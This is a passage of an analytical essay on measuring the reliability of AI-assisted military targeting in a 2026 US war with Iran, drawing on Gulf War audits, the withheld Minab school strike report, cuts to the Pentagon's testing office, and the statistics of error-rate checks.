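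The embassy's estimate could have been wrong too, and crews could have hit the same truck twice after the North Vietnamese repaired it. But a claim that exceeds the enemy's whole stock is a useful warning, and outsiders can check for this without information about individual strikes. A similar check on Iran would compare the number of missile launchers Central Command claims to have destroyed with independent estimates of how many Iran had.

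*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), GAO's review of the 1991 air campaign, came out six years after the war and covered much more than the Patriot missile. It found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had made many claims about advanced weapons that were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. The weapons included the F-117 stealth bomber, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs.

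The quality of the evidence varied by target. The data showed clear success against oil and electrical installations, and less against air defences and command systems. Success against mobile Scuds, the Republican Guard and nuclear sites was hardest to measure. This makes AI difficult to evaluate, because an aid should help most with targets that move or hide, and its most valuable results are therefore likely to be the least certain.

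GAO also warned against drawing broad lessons from the campaign. The coalition had almost six months to plan, the terrain and climate suited air strikes, and Iraq used few electronic countermeasures. The Iran campaign also began with long-prepared targets, so even a good record there would be weak evidence about a war in which most targets appeared after the fighting started.

### What outsiders can check in 2026

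Outsiders can check some claims about combat far better than they could in 1991, because commercial satellite images show many destroyed buildings and volunteers can search thousands of photographs and videos. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) describes how the group spent months documenting the deaths at the Minab school. The group published the victims' names and ages. Such work can establish that a strike hit the wrong place and how many people died, but not whether software proposed the target or what a reviewer saw before approving it.

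Official reports provide little of the information needed to test claims about combat. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) is the first in a series of quarterly reports to Congress on the Iran war and covers events up to 30 June. It puts the cost of the war at $33.4 billion, including $22.3 billion for munitions, and the number of wounded American service members at 417. Its chapters cover the mission, American losses, diplomacy and economic measures, but none is devoted to targeting, civilian casualties or AI.

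GAO's October 2026 survey of officials on ten AI projects covers the technology directly, but it is mainly about management. KJZZ reports that six officials told the auditors their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The office that teaches those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. These findings help show whether the Pentagon is set up to notice errors, but they do not measure how often any system makes one. The sample is also small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials were unsure about monitoring after deployment. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, the share across all projects could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

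The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees trials of new systems with ordinary military users, is the body best placed to publish error rates. Congress created it in 1983, after failures of the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and made it independent of the services whose systems it assesses. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of new systems.

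Sources measure the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office differently. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians, and a limit of 46 afterwards. An August letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO's figure of 126 authorised civilian posts falling to 30. The most likely explanation for the gap between 82 and 126 is that many of the authorised posts were vacant. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, but the number per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six.

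Some of the removals from the list are harmless. Some programmes left because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that this made undocumented faults more likely to reach the troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

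Command systems may have lost more oversight than most. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the office closed the directorate that covered networked, space and missile-defence systems. The office also created a directorate for space and strategic warfare, which may have taken over part of the work.

By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter from members of Congress. Those reports describe how earlier systems performed in operational tests, which would have given researchers a baseline.

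### The withheld report on Minab

In March the White House promised to release the full investigation of the Minab strike (Dawn, *US Department of War will release full investigation into Minab school killing*, 2026). Lawmakers say that the general in charge submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent). In May the head of Central Command called the inquiry complex but close to finished (Stewart and Zengerle, *US probe strike Iran girls school near conclusion, US admiral says*, 2026).

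By October, aides to Hegseth had told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. As far as press coverage shows, the Pentagon had still not published the report by 5 December 2026, 40 weeks after the strike. By comparison, the official explanation of the Belgrade bombing took 11 weeks.

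The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give its final report on Minab to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The bill would not guarantee publication, and the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon described the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft also calls for the release of investigations into Minab and other cases of civilian harm.

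The Army has been somewhat more open about an attack on its own troops. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The Army gave the families a report of nearly 400 pages, which the Associated Press obtained on 2 December. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) notes that more than 50 pages are completely blank. In the readable parts, soldiers' sworn statements about weak defences conflict with the Army's conclusion that it had made every effort to protect them. No radar detected the drone and no alarm sounded, so the defences failed without warning, as at Dhahran. Journalists can compare the Army's conclusion with at least some of its evidence, which nobody outside the government can yet do for Minab.

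The Pentagon has a fair reason for some delay. GAO published its main findings on Patriot 19 months after the Gulf War ended, but American aircraft were still striking Iran in September, according to Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*. Details of how Maven chooses targets could help an enemy avoid being targeted. That risk is a reason to redact parts of the report, but it does not explain a delay timed to an election.

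### What a count of strikes leaves out

Even publishing every mistaken strike would not show how reliable an aid is. In a hypothetical example, two headquarters each strike 909 targets, nine of them by mistake.

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound targets proposed by software | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong targets proposed by software | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong targets refused by reviewers | 91 | 1 |
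| Wrong targets struck | 9 | 9 |

Suppose force A has poor software and excellent reviewers, while force B has good software and reviewers who catch almost nothing. If both later work so fast that reviewers approve everything, A will strike 100 wrong targets and B only ten. The public would have had no warning of this difference, because refused strikes leave no visible evidence. Without records of refusals, it is also impossible to settle the sceptics' claim that human approval becomes a formality.

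Some outcomes are easier to notice than others. A strike on a full school makes news around the world, while a strike on an empty shed may never be reported. Nobody can observe the attack that a destroyed launcher would have made, and people seldom blame a decision aid for a launcher it overlooked. A list of known disasters is therefore little help in judging the average quality of decisions. In 1991 the bias favoured the Patriot system, because a Patriot exploding in the night sky looked like a success and many Scuds fell in the desert or the sea.

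Without a comparison group, even an accurate error rate is hard to interpret. Suppose investigators find that 2% of AI-assisted targets were wrong. That would be an improvement if the same staff got 4% wrong by hand, and a serious failure if they got 0.5% wrong. The best comparison would be with targets that the same headquarters prepared without AI in the same weeks.

### How much 300 clean checks prove

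If an independent team rechecks 300 randomly chosen targets and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, the chance of finding no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 1,000 targets a day, the pace of the first day in Iran, that rate would mean ten mistakes a day.

The true rate could also be zero, so the result is not evidence that ten mistakes are happening. But to rule out more than one a day with the same confidence, the team would need about 3,000 checks without an error. At two hours each, the checks would take one analyst roughly three years of full-time work, or a team of 20 about two months, which is little work for a system used by more than 100,000 people.

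The calculation assumes that the team notices every error in the files it checks. If it notices only half of them, 300 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of 2%, or 20 mistakes a day. At Minab, repeated reviews missed the error. The files also have to be chosen at random. If commanders choose which files to send, or investigators look only at strikes that caused complaints, the result applies only to those cases.

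### Records for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of command with and without AI would need the following records for both kinds of target.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every proposed target, who or what proposed it, and the software version | Error rates for people, software and each version |
| Every refusal and the reason for it | Mistakes that reviewers caught and sound targets they rejected |
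| The evidence each reviewer opened, its date, and the time spent on it | Whether the check was independent, and whether faster review is worse |
| Every warning, and who overrode it | Whether an alert was missing or somebody ignored it |
| Targets that later turned out to have been missed | The share of real targets that the aid finds |
| Place, target type, weapon, rules of engagement and expected civilian harm | Which strikes are similar enough to compare |
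| Damage and casualties afterwards, with "unknown" as a separate answer | Results that do not count a lack of searching as success |
| Running time, faults and software changes | Failures that build up slowly, as at Dhahran |

Staff would also need to recheck a random sample of both approved and refused targets, using evidence that neither the software nor the first reviewer had. The checkers should not know whether a person or a machine proposed each target, and they should work outside the programme they are judging. The team that assessed Patriot for the Army came mainly from the Patriot programme office, related Army offices and Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, and the Army paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis.

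Even with these records, the comparison would be skewed if staff used AI mainly for easy targets. A headquarters could avoid this by choosing at random which non-urgent targets to prepare with AI and which by hand, then fully vetting all of them before any strike, so that no target gets less checking than it does now.

Collecting the data should be easier than in 1991, because a digital targeting system can log most of these actions as people work. Parts of the government already want something similar. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* called for evaluations to consider performance data from every phase of a system's life. In a June 2026 letter, GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test data, which a contractor currently manages.

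Secrecy limits what the armed forces can publish, because an enemy could exploit the news that, for example, a detector fails in snow. Auditors with security clearances could still examine individual cases to compare results with and without AI, then publish only totals after a delay. They should at least report how many targets they checked, how they chose them, how many were wrong with and without AI, and how many they could not classify as right or wrong.
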